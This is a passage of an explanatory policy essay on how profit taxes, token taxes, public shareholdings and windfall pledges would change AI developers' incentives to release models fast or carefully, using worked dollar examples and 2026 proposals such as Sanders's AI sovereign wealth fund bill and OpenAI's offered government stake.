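# How taxes, equity stakes and profit pledges change AI developers' incentives to take risks

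## What it means to take a share of an AI developer's profit

AI developers are companies that train and sell artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If AI turns out to be as profitable as their investors hope, most of the money will go to the companies' owners. Governments, scholars and the companies themselves have proposed ways to pass some of it to everyone else. A public share is any part of a developer's profit or value that goes to the public, and its recipient is the treasury, public fund, foundation or charity that collects it. Much of the debate concerns fairness and revenue, but a public share also changes what a developer stands to gain or lose from decisions such as whether to release a model before it is fully tested. It also gives the recipient a financial interest in those decisions.

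The public can get a share of an AI developer's profit in three ways. A government can tax the developer, a public body can hold shares in it, or the developer can bind itself through a windfall clause (a binding promise to give away a set part of extremely large profits) or a profit cap (a limit on what investors may receive, with the excess going to another body). The choice became a political issue in the United States in 2026. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, outlined a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in AI growth. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill on June 2 to take half the stock of the largest AI firms, and that three days later President Trump said the government might take stakes of its own. OpenAI then discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth about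 $42.6 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake*. By September there was also a bill for a token tax, a charge on the amount of AI output sold. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the tax as a way to pay for housing, infrastructure and care work as automation spreads. Much of this was still at the discussion stage in the summer, and the White House had released no details of its idea as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

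### Four things that "risk" can mean

Whether a public share makes a developer more careful depends on what "risk" means, and here it can mean at least four different things.

Commercial risk is how widely a company's own profits may vary, including into losses. Corporate finance researchers usually measure this kind of risk. AI developers' losses are already large. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI documents that project losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, including $14 billion in 2026. Elon Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Anthropic is a partial exception, as it was on pace in June for its first profitable quarter.

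A company hides profit when it reports less than it earned, say by paying an inflated licence fee to an affiliate in a low-tax country. Unlike a gamble, this doesn't put the money at risk, but it leaves less for the recipient of the share. A public share that seems sensible may therefore collect very little if the developer can reduce the reported profit it is based on.

Fast deployment means releasing a model sooner, and with less testing, than the developer would choose if no rival were close behind. This often raises commercial risk, but not always, because customers may leave while the developer waits. *Sharing Risk with the Government* (Ljungqvist, Zhang and Zuo, 2015) studies how American companies respond to changes in state profit taxes. It finds that one of the main ways companies made their earnings steadier was to shorten their operating cycles, so that less capital sat in inventory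 waiting to earn a return. For a company whose costly inventory is a trained model, the nearest equivalent might be to release the model sooner, which would lower the company's commercial risk.

External harm, finally, is damage from an AI system that falls on people other than the company's owners. A model that helps criminals break into hospital networks could cause a great deal of external harm while earning its developer a steady income. Conversely, a developer could bet all its capital on a new chip design and ruin only its investors. But large enough bets also put outsiders at risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that society at large may bear some of the costs if AI investment goes through a boom and bust.

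### Two ways to release a model

Ljungqvist and colleagues begin their study with a small numerical example that is useful well beyond taxes. A company can choose project A, which earns $40 whatever happens, or project B, which earns $100 if things go well and loses $20 if they go badly, with equal chances. Read the dollars as millions, and the projects as two ways to release the same AI model. The careful release, after full testing, earns $40 million for certain. The fast release earns $100 million if the model works and reaches the market first, and loses $20 million if it fails in customers' hands. Its average value is

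½ × $100 million + ½ × (−$20 million) = $40 million,

the same as for the careful release. A risk-neutral developer, meaning one that looks only at the average, is therefore indifferent between them.

The example is useful because the two options are tied, so even a small incentive in either direction settles the choice. But it shows only the direction of an incentive, not whether the incentive is big enough to matter. If the fast release were worth twice as much as the careful one, a mild incentive to be careful would change nothing.

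Risk neutrality is also a harder assumption to justify for AI developers. Ljungqvist and colleagues assume that the project's risk is specific to the company, so investors can offset it by holding shares in many companies, though they add that their argument does not depend on the firm being risk-neutral. That is harder with AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, a handful of technology companies with significant AI activities make up more than 40% of the market value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. An investor who holds the whole index therefore already has a large bet on AI, and a public fund that held only AI companies would have a larger one. Such owners might have some reason to prefer the careful release even when both options have the same expected profit.

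Other owners have a reason to prefer the fast one. Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they put in. Suppose the owners have only $5 million at stake in the developer. If the fast release fails they lose that $5 million, and lenders, suppliers and anyone else to whom the company owes money absorb the remaining $15 million. For the owners the fast release is now worth

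½ × $100 million + ½ × (−$5 million) = $47.5 million,

and they are no longer indifferent. The release itself is no better than before. On average, $7.5 million of value has moved from the creditors to the owners. The owners would even accept a worse gamble: if success paid only $90 million, the fast release would be worth $35 million to owners and creditors together, less than the careful one, and still $42.5 million to the owners alone.

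Creditors know that limited liability can encourage owners to take risks, and Ljungqvist and colleagues point to debt covenants, the conditions lenders write into loan contracts, as one limit on that risk-taking. Limited liability also has less effect on the owners of large companies. OpenAI's March funding round valued it at $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, and the owners of a company worth that much would bear a $20 million loss in full. Limited liability changes their incentives only when a failure could cost more than the whole company is worth, so it matters most for thinly funded start-ups and for disasters.

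So far all the losses have fallen on people who chose to deal with the company. If the failed release also does $60 million of external harm, which the developer does not pay for, society loses $80 million in the bad case (the company's $20 million plus the $60 million). The fast release is then worth only $10 million to society on average.

| $ million | If it goes well | If it goes badly | Average |
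|---|---|---|---|
| Careful release | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Fast release, for owners and creditors together | 100 | −20 | 40 |
| Fast release, for owners with $5 million at stake | 100 | −5 | 47.5 |
| Fast release, for society | 100 | −80 | 10 |

The last line is only a rough account of society's interest, because it leaves out whatever customers gain from having the model earlier, which might be considerable. But the gap between the last two lines is wide. Society would rather wait if the chance of failure is above one in three, owners and creditors together if it is above one in two, and owners with limited liability if it is above four in seven, or about 57%. When the chance of failure is between a third and 57%, the owners want a release that society would be better off without. Making the developer liable for the harm would not be enough to change their minds, because owners with $5 million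 at stake lose the same $5 million whether the company's bill is $20 million or $80 million.

### The shapes of claims

What a public share does to all this depends on how the payment moves as profit rises.

Some claims rise and fall in proportion to profit. Somebody who takes a tenth of all profits and bears a tenth of all losses gets $4 million from the careful release. They gain $10 million or lose $2 million from the fast one, which also averages $4 million, so they have no preference either. An ordinary shareholding comes close to this, although limited liability shields public and private shareholders alike from part of the loss.

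Other claims stop growing once profit is high enough. A lender, for example, collects the agreed interest and nothing more, however well the company does. Another example is a claim to a tenth of profit up to $40 million, with no share of profit above that or of losses. The careful release pays the holder of this claim $4 million. The fast release pays $4 million or nothing, an average of $2 million, so the holder would much prefer the careful release.

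A claim can also cover only profit above a high threshold. Suppose a charity is entitled to a fifth of any profit above $60 million. It gets nothing from the careful release, while the fast release gives it $8 million half the time, which averages $4 million. The charity therefore gets money only if the developer takes the risk and succeeds. A windfall clause gives its recipient this kind of claim, and so does a profit cap.

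If the holder of a claim gets a larger share of each extra dollar as profit rises, a gamble pays the holder more on average than a sure profit equal to the gamble's average profit. If that share shrinks as profit rises, the gamble pays less. Limited liability gives owners the first kind of claim because it caps their losses at $5 million without capping their gains, which is where the $47.5 million came from.

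Every dollar the recipient collects comes from the developer, so a claim that makes one of them more willing to gamble makes the other less willing. Under the charity's claim, the developer keeps $40 million from the careful release, and either makes $92 million or loses $20 million from the fast one. The fast release averages $36 million, so a developer that bears its own losses would now choose the careful one. But if the owners can lose only $5 million, the fast release is still worth an average of $43.5 million to them. The claim moves them toward caution, but not enough to make them choose the careful release.

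The legal name of a public share is a poor guide to how the public's take varies with profit. Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* divides current proposals into those that would redistribute income through taxation and those that would spread ownership from the start. Sanders's bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would do both. It would impose an excise tax, a tax on a particular activity, on companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI businesses. Companies would pay it in newly issued shares until the Treasury held half of every class of stock, and pay again whenever they issued more. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, written by scholars who propose such a tax, cites as precedent a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. Whatever the courts make of the comparison,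 once a company has paid, the public holds a claim that rises and falls with its profit. A conventional profit tax can work differently, because the state takes part of every gain but may refund little or nothing on a loss, which favours the careful release in the example. A token tax depends on sales, so a developer would owe it even in a year when it lost money.

### What the developer wants, and what the recipient wants

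So evaluating any design means asking how it affects what the developer and the recipient each want.

A share of a developer's profit gives the recipient a reason to want the developer to profit, which matters most when the recipient also has power over the developer. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and concludes that the government would then have a financial reason to help such companies grow. The government also has a say over releases. Lichtenberg reports that an executive order of June 2 asks developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day review before release. If the state held shares and a reviewer wanted another month of tests, the delay would cost the state money. Unlike a private investor, though, the state also answers to the people who would suffer the external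 harm. Which interest prevails probably depends on who inside the state holds the shares and who spends the proceeds.

Under the U.S. Senate bill, the fund's representatives on company boards would have to advance goals that include public safety and worker welfare, even against the company's financial interests, and the fund could not bail out a failing developer. But Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing, so it would have more to spend when AI companies' share prices were higher.

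## The case for taxing AI profits

Supporters of taxation want the public to share in AI profits without giving the government seats on company boards. A tax can cover every profitable company, and a legislature can raise or lower it as the industry changes. The officials who collect it have no vote on when to release a model. Under the Senate bill, by contrast, the same shares would give the government both income and influence over the companies.

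The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who wrote a book together on AI and democracy, object to that combination in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026). They share the senator's two aims, to spread the money and to give the public a say in how companies develop AI, but they think each aim needs its own tool. Like Axios, they expect a government that owns shares to want its companies to grow, and they see Norway's oil holdings as a warning. They warn that such a government might relax regulation or hold back competitors, and that the fund's managers would promote the chip maker Nvidia's sales as keenly as any private investor.

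They would raise money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed levy on the energy that data centres use. It was one of several plans in circulation before the midterm elections, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). They would steer AI through regulation and a "public option", meaning models that governments build and run and that private companies have to match or beat. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss public model, though they concede that its performance doesn't seriously compete with that of the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models.

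Some people who want to tax AI would use taxes both to raise money and to discourage harm. Ramzanali (2026) argues in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that taxes can discourage layoffs and speculative investment, make data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours, and check corporate power, as well as raise revenue. But Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that a tax which sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably isn't slowing AI down much. This is a good reason not to expect one tax to do both jobs. The objection doesn't apply to a tax meant only to discourage something harmful, since such a tax works best when it collects nothing.

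### Does a tax keep the government disinterested?

Taxing profits instead of owning shares only partly removes a government's conflict of interest. A treasury that takes 40% of a developer's profits has about as much interest in this year's profits as a fund with 40% of the shares. The government has no shareholder vote, but it still regulates the developer. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), who favour token taxes, raise a version of this worry in *Position*. They compare a government that relies on AI revenue to one that relies on oil revenue, which has less reason to look after its citizens because it doesn't depend on their work.

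A general tax has an advantage here that a tax on AI alone lacks, because it also gives the treasury a stake in the profits of companies that a bad release would damage. Take the two releases from the earlier example, and suppose the state taxes all companies' profits at 40% and refunds 40% of their losses. The careful release brings the treasury $16 million. The fast one brings in $40 million or costs $8 million, which also averages $16 million. But suppose the $60 million of external harm falls on banks and retailers. Their taxable profits drop by $60 million, and the treasury loses another $24 million. The fast release is now worth

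½ × $40 million + ½ × (−$32 million) = $4 million

to the treasury, against $16 million for the careful one. Those are exactly 40% of the values to society, $10 million and $40 million. A fund that held only AI shares would still be indifferent. The correction works only for harm that reduces somebody's taxable income, however, and much of the harm people fear from AI, deaths above all, would barely register in tax receipts.

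Gordon and Patel also prefer general taxes, but for fiscal reasons. They cite projections by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, in which AI growth leaves American federal debt lower than it would otherwise be in every scenario. Even in the best scenario, though, debt rises from 101% of national output today to about 126% by 2056. Gordon and Patel think taxing income from capital more effectively in all industries would be better than singling out AI.

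### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Both companies have raised the possibility of higher taxes, though neither has named a rate. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers the possibility that AI permanently reduces the demand for labour on a large scale in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Governments would then probably have to support the incomes of many workers over the long term, and could pay for this with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. He gives no unemployment figure at which this should happen. He proposes separate rules for dangerous models, under which independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four kinds of risk and the government could block a release. Like Schneier and Sanders, he would use taxes to raise revenue and rely on regulation to control AI.

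The Economic Policy Framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay sets out three levels of disruption: unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks. New taxes appear only at the third level. The candidates include higher capital gains taxes, broad taxes on consumption, and levies on AI use measured by tokens, computing power or revenue, but Anthropic writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that situation. American unemployment was 4.3% when the framework came out, Fortune (2026) reported in June. At the 5% level, well before any new taxes, Anthropic already proposes citizens' savings accounts that could hold stock in AI companies.

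A tax that starts only after mass unemployment gives a developer little reason to behave differently now. No single company controls the national unemployment rate that would trigger it. AI companies as a group might gain from keeping unemployment below the trigger, but a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. Anthropic makes the same point about efforts to slow job losses. It had already written in *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) that taxes on tokens and computing power deserved serious study, even though they would reduce its revenue and profits.

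OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, suggests relying more on taxes on capital. Fortune (2026) quotes a sentence from it that lists higher taxes on large capital gains, on corporate income, or on "sustained AI-driven returns", and adds possible taxes related to automated labour. The paper describes its ideas as exploratory and a starting point for discussion. The phrase about sustained returns is vague, but it comes close to an idea that economists have worked out in some detail.

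### Taxing rents

A rent is profit beyond what is needed to make an investment worthwhile. If investors would fund a data centre for a return of 10% and it earns 25%, the extra 15 percentage points are rent. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) separate rent from the "normal return", the minimum that investors require given the risk. A tax on the normal return stops some investments from going ahead, but a tax on rent doesn't, because the investors would have accepted less. Korinek and Lockwood expect rents to matter more as AI develops, since a few companies may dominate the market and own things that nobody can reproduce, such as unique datasets.

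Tax authorities can't observe rent directly, but in theory a cash-flow tax isolates it. The company deducts the whole cost of an investment in the year it spends the money, and gets no deduction for interest. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training a model that will bring in $130 million in present value, meaning what the future income is worth today. Without tax the gain is $30 million. With a 40% cash-flow tax, the deduction saves the developer $40 million, so the training costs it $60 million. The tax later takes $52 million of the income and leaves $78 million:

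$78 million − $60 million = $18 million.

A profitable investment earns less after the tax, but it is still profitable. An investment that would have lost $10 million now loses $6 million, which is still a loss. In effect, the state pays 40% of the cost of every investment and receives 40% of the proceeds, so the tax doesn't change which investments are worth making.

This works because of the timing of the deduction. Suppose investors require a 10% annual return, and a developer can spend $100 million on chips that bring in $112 million after a year and are then worthless. That income is worth about $101.8 million today, so the purchase is just worthwhile before tax. If the developer can deduct the cost only when the chips wear out, it pays 40% of the $12 million profit and keeps $107.2 million. That is worth about $97.5 million today, so it won't buy the chips. Under the cash-flow tax,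 it would deduct the cost immediately, paying a net $60 million for after-tax income worth about $61.1 million today, so it would buy them.

Korinek and Lockwood note that American corporate tax already goes some way in this direction, because companies can deduct both depreciation and interest. According to Brookings, the economists William Gale, Adam Looney and Elena Patel propose completing the change with a "destination-based" cash-flow tax. Under such a tax, a country taxes sales to its own customers, wherever the seller is.

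A neutral tax does not make AI development safer. Under the same 40% tax, with losses refunded, the careful release earns the developer $24 million, and the fast one either earns $60 million or loses $12 million, which averages $24 million. The developer is still indifferent between the two, and has no more reason than before to care about the $60 million of harm to others. Korinek and Lockwood study taxes only as a way to raise revenue, and explicitly set aside taxes that would make developers pay for social harms or existential risks. When they write that a tax on rent causes no distortion, they mean that it doesn't change the developer's choice, which is good only if that choice was a good one.

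### Where the neutral tax runs into trouble

Korinek and Lockwood name two practical problems. The state has to treat gains and losses alike, and a developer with no profits has nothing to deduct its spending from. To keep the tax neutral, the treasury would have to either pay a loss-making AI company 40% of its investment, which few legislatures seem likely to approve, or let it carry the deduction forward with interest.

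The other problem is that a large profit may be a reward for taking a risk rather than a rent. Suppose ten developers each spend $100 million on the same kind of long shot. Nine get nothing back, and one gets $1.1 billion. The winner reports a profit of $1 billion, but the average gain across all ten is only $10 million. If the state takes 40% of the winner's profit and refunds 40% of the losers' spending, it collects $400 million and pays back $360 million, and the average gain falls to $6 million. If it refunds nothing, the average developer loses $30 million, so developers who understand the odds won't try.

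The same problem affects windfall taxes, which apply when profits pass a threshold. Gordon and Patel write that taxing a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact, though they expect such windfalls to be hard to capture and the revenue to take years. But a tax based on a threshold can also fall on the one success that pays for nine failures, which isn't a true windfall. A graduated tax, like the one Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes, has the same problem if its rates rise with profit. Both taxes take a larger share of the best outcomes, as the charity's claim did in the earlier example, so they favour the careful release. That is a flaw if investment is the only concern, but it may be an advantage when a gamble endangers outsiders.

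Supporters of the tax see it as an advantage that legislatures can change it, but changes can also make the tax less neutral. Suppose the developer deducts its $100 million of training costs when the rate is 20%, and the legislature raises the rate to 40% before the $130 million of income arrives. The training costs $80 million after tax and returns $78 million, so a project that gains $30 million before tax loses $2 million after it. A developer that expects such a rise will invest less. If it has already trained the model, it has a reason to release early and earn what it can at the lower rate. Anthropic's third level, which includes new taxes after a crisis begins, might have this effect if companies saw the crisis coming.

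Some economists doubt that neutrality deserves so much attention. Korinek and Lockwood describe two stages. In the first, people earn little from work but still do most of the consuming, so governments should mainly tax consumption. In the second, AI systems absorb much of what the economy produces, and governments have to tax capital directly. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, which responds to an earlier version of their paper, Weinzierl (2025) finds both changes less radical than they do, because most rich countries already tax consumption and capital. Weinzierl worries more about displaced workers and about whether people will see the economic system as legitimate. Taxing the owners of AI might reduce investment somewhat but still be worthwhile if it preserved that legitimacy, especially in a world of abundance. Weinzierl also doubts that a universal basic income would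 be enough, and suggests subsidizing work, including work that the market doesn't reward today.

Korinek and Lockwood addressed part of this in the version they published in January 2026. They list ways in which current tax systems already suit advanced AI well, and they thank Weinzierl for comments on the point. Their main results still concern efficiency, and their model isn't built to assess Weinzierl's argument about legitimacy. Legitimacy matters because a tax that voters think is unfair may not last, even if it is neutral.

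### Token taxes

A token tax avoids the problem of measuring profit. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model processes and generates, and developers already bill many customers by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, a developer would pay the government 10 cents for every $1 it bills a customer. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so the developer couldn't avoid the tax by moving profits to a tax haven. Companies below a revenue threshold would pay nothing. Cloud computing firms would check the token counts, but Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to do this without access to the model's inner workings.

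They would also exempt businesses that buy AI to produce something else. They follow Korinek and Lockwood, who support token taxes only on final use because taxing business inputs discourages efficient production. With that exemption, a token tax resembles an ordinary sales tax on consumers. A legislature seeking revenue might not keep the exemption, since much of the money in AI comes from businesses.

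The tax has very different effects on different sellers. Suppose three developers each sell a service for $10 and can't raise the price:

| Cost of the service | Profit before tax | After a 10% token tax | After a 40% profit tax with losses refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.20 |
| $9.50 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.30 |
| $11.00 | −$1.00 | −$2.00 | −$0.60 |

The first developer loses half its profit, because the share of profit that the tax takes is its rate (10%) divided by the profit margin (20%). The second developer had a profitable service and now has a reason to withdraw it. The third was already losing money and now loses twice as much. If all of xAI's $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025 had come from taxable sales, a 10% tax that it couldn't pass on would have added $320 million to its losses.

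Developers would pass some of the cost on to customers, and Irwin and colleagues worry that higher prices could exclude people who can barely afford AI now. Whoever bears the cost, the tax slows deployment by removing the least profitable uses, which aren't necessarily the dangerous ones. A service that helps criminals break into computer networks could have a high profit margin. Gordon and Patel similarly object that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike.

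A tax on AI sales also misses AI that nobody sells. Irwin and colleagues point out that a company can run an open model on its own computers and never buy a taxable token. They are writing about customers, but a developer that uses its own model makes no sale either, so a tax at the point of sale would probably favour use inside the developer. Suppose a developer can earn $2 by selling some computing capacity to consumers, or gain $1.50 by using it for its own research. Without a tax, it would sell. Under the tax in the table, the sale would earn only $1, so the developer would do the research instead. A profit tax would avoid this if the benefits of the research eventually appeared in taxable profits. At a 40% rate, the sale would be worth $1.20 and the research 90 cents, so the developer would still sell.

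The size of this effect is uncertain. If business customers were exempt, the tax would put only sales to consumers at a disadvantage. In-house use isn't always more dangerous either, since a model that stays inside the company can't fail while customers are using it. But outsiders have less chance to notice when something goes wrong inside the company, and a token tax could push developers a little further toward automated AI research, one of the four risks for which Amodei wants mandatory testing.

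## The case for public shareholdings in AI companies

A token tax misses any model that a developer uses only for its own research. If the public owns shares in the developer, it gains from any research that makes the company more valuable, even if that research never leads to a sale. Shares can also carry votes, which some supporters of public ownership value at least as much as the money.

The proposals differ over whether companies must give up shares and whether those shares would carry votes. Senator Sanders's bill would require large AI companies to hand over voting shares. OpenAI has discussed giving some shares away, and President Trump likes the idea. The economist Dean Baker would make companies give the government non-voting shares, which receive the same dividends and buybacks as other shares, and would abolish the corporate income tax in exchange.

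### Compulsory shares with votes

Sanders's bill puts into practice an idea from two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz. *Sharing the Algorithm* proposes a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in newly issued shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that developers trained their models on the work and conversations of nearly everyone without asking, and that lawsuits and licence fees would bring most creators very little. They would compensate society as a whole because they see the loss as a collective one. In a small precedent, people who sued the facial recognition company Clearview AI won a 23% stake in it through a settlement that a judge approved in 2025.

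Bearer-Friend and Polcz also want the public to have a voice in the boardroom. An owner has direct access to information and can step in before something goes wrong, while a regulator more often reacts afterwards. They also see practical advantages in taking shares rather than taxing profits. A developer may lose money for years before it owes any income tax, but it can issue shares immediately. The new shares dilute every existing holding, including that of a foreign investor such as a Saudi state fund that owns part of an American developer.

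They don't name a tax rate, but they want it high enough to give the public a real voice and compensate workers and creators, and low enough not to drive away much private investment. They don't want the public to have a controlling stake. They accept that the tax would slow AI down, partly because investors would put in less and partly because the public's representatives might delay some projects. They think both effects would do less harm than AI is already doing.

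Sanders went further and proposed a 50% public stake. The U.S. Senate bill sets a threshold of $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment, advanced robotics, and models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would be worth half as much. A company that paid too little would face a penalty rate of 60%.

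A company with other lines of business, as Google has with advertising, would first have to split off its AI business within 90 days. The separated AI company couldn't lend to the other business, share directors with it or enter a joint venture with it. The split addresses a problem that Bearer-Friend and Polcz left open. If the public takes shares in the whole of Google, it also gets part of the advertising business, but if it takes shares only in an AI subsidiary, the parent can arrange for the subsidiary to earn little. However, the split may reduce safety, because an AI business inside Google can use advertising profits to pay for damage it causes, while a separate company would have less to lose and so more reason to take risks.

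Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would pick them from lists submitted by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. They couldn't own shares in AI companies and would have to publish their votes every quarter. They would elect as many directors to each company's board as the fund's votes allowed. The bill also forbids them to use the fund's votes in rival companies to coordinate how those companies compete.

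Sanders's case is as much about control as about money. In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he says that Americans must be able to slow AI down, and that the commission would use its votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people". Half the votes would suit that purpose well, because the fund could stop anything that needs a majority of shareholders, though it couldn't pass anything alone. Half the board seats would probably work in much the same way, but only for decisions that come before the board. If managers can release a model without asking the board, a tied vote there wouldn't stop them.

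The fund would also bring in considerable money. Sanders's office values it at $7 trillion, and a 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. His office adds that if AI companies lose value, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but if share prices halved and stayed there, the payout would drop to $175 billion, and a government that had come to rely on the money would face a shortfall.

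Other supporters put less weight on the payout. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends". The American Action Forum, which opposes such stakes, warns in *An End to AI Competition?* that a government role in the boardroom would create perverse incentives.

The bill has not become law. When Sanders released the text in June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse then, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his, and it would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

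### Shares as a gift

Trump and OpenAI prefer a voluntary arrangement. OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund would include people who own no investments, and a U.S. Senate summary of the Sanders bill cites the proposal as support. Altman asked to meet Sanders in early June. He told the senator that he too wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but couldn't support a 50% stake, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). The same week, Trump told reporters that the idea "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". His administration had already taken a 10% stake in the chip maker Intel.

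OpenAI offered to donate between 1% and 5% of its shares to start the fund. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI had discussed the plan with the White House for more than a year, and that the plan would need no taxpayers' money. Altman argues that a financial stake is the best way for the public to share in the gains from AI.

The gift would be small on its own. A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion in the summer, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% a year, as Sanders's would, each person would get about $6 a year. The amounts would grow if other developers joined or if OpenAI became much more valuable, which is presumably what Altman has in mind.

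Critics ask what the companies would get in return. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, writing for the LPE Project, call the voluntary approach a form of corruption, in which companies bribe the president to hold back regulation. They expect such deals to produce non-voting stakes that a later administration could undo. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A 5% gift costs the other owners 5% of the company, so they come out ahead if it prevents rules that would have cost them more. Nobody has shown that OpenAI made the offer for this reason, but the motive is hard to rule out when the company and the White House negotiate the stake in private.

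In June, Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that Trump's version lacked a legal mechanism. OpenAI and the Trump administration were still in early talks in July, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). In October, Cameron (2026) still described a government AI fund as an idea in circulation in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, and neither OpenAI nor the White House appears to have announced a deal by early December.

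### Shares instead of corporate tax

Baker's proposal is older and is not specific to AI. He has argued since 2014 that the government should own a share of each company equal to the corporate tax rate, now 21%, instead of taxing its profits. Avi-Yonah, in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, summarizes the reasoning. The corporate tax already makes the government a kind of partner, since the government takes 21% of a profitable company's earnings and lets an unprofitable one deduct its losses from later taxable profits. Owning shares would make the government an ordinary partner, receiving the same amount per share as other shareholders whenever the company paid a dividend or bought back shares.

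Baker also expects shares to be harder for companies to avoid than taxes. The shares he proposes would carry no votes, so officials would have no say in how a company is run. In 2025 the tax scholars Joseph Bankman and Mark Gergen proposed a version that also uses non-voting shares. Neither proposal appears to have become a bill in Congress.

The change would remove a small reason for an AI developer to be careful. In the earlier example, the careful release earns $40 million, and the fast one earns $100 million or loses $20 million. Under a 21% profit tax that refunds nothing on losses, the developer keeps $31.6 million from the careful release. It keeps $79 million or loses the full $20 million from the fast one, an average of $29.5 million, so it prefers the careful release. If the government instead owns 21% of the shares, the other owners expect $31.6 million from either release. Real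 tax systems fall between these two cases, because most companies can use at least part of their losses later.

### What a 30% stake does to the two releases

The same thing happens at any size of stake. Suppose the public owns 30% of the developer. From the careful release the private owners get 70% of $40 million, which is $28 million, and the public gets $12 million. From the fast one the private owners gain $70 million or lose $14 million, and the public gains $30 million or loses $6 million. The averages are again

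½ × $70 million + ½ × (−$14 million) = $28 million for the private owners, and

½ × $30 million + ½ × (−$6 million) = $12 million for the public.

The stake therefore does not change which release the private owners prefer. It makes them poorer and gives the public fund the same financial interest as theirs.

That interest isn't always a good one to share. If all the owners together have only $5 million at stake, creditors bear most of a failure and the fast release becomes the better one for both groups of owners. A fund that looked only at its returns would then vote for it. If the fund also counts the $60 million of external harm from a failed release, it reaches the opposite conclusion, even when the owners bear their losses in full:

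| Average value, $ million | Careful release | Fast release |
|---|---|---|
| Private owners (70%) | 28 | 28 |
| Public fund (30%) | 12 | 12 |
| Private owners, if all owners together can lose only $5 million | 28 | 33.25 |
| Public fund, if all owners together can lose only $5 million | 12 | 14.25 |
| Public fund, if owners bear all losses and it counts the external harm | 12 | −18 |

This is the strongest part of the case for voting shares. A non-voting stake gives the state a reason to favor whatever the private owners favor, but no new way to act on its other concerns. A voting stake lets it act on the last line of the table, provided its representatives see that as their job, as Sanders's bill says they should. But with a 30% stake, the fund would lose to private owners who voted together, so a shareholding meant to block harmful releases has to be about as large as the one in Sanders's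 bill or come with a special veto.

### One levy or several

The example assumes the public already owns its shares. How the public acquired them, and whether it might acquire more later, can matter more to a developer than the size of the stake.

A one-time levy does not affect decisions made after it. Suppose the public already holds a 30% stake, and the developer is deciding whether to spend $100 million of its own cash on training a model that will bring in $130 million in present value. The private owners in effect put up $70 million and get back $91 million, so the project is still worthwhile. The public bears the other $30 million of the cost, because it already owned 30% of the company's cash.

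Now suppose the private owners expect a second 30% levy before the income arrives. They would still put up $70 million, but they would own only 49% of the company (70% of 70%) when the income arrived. Their share of the income would be $63.7 million, so they would turn the project down because it would lose them $6.3 million instead of gaining them $21 million.

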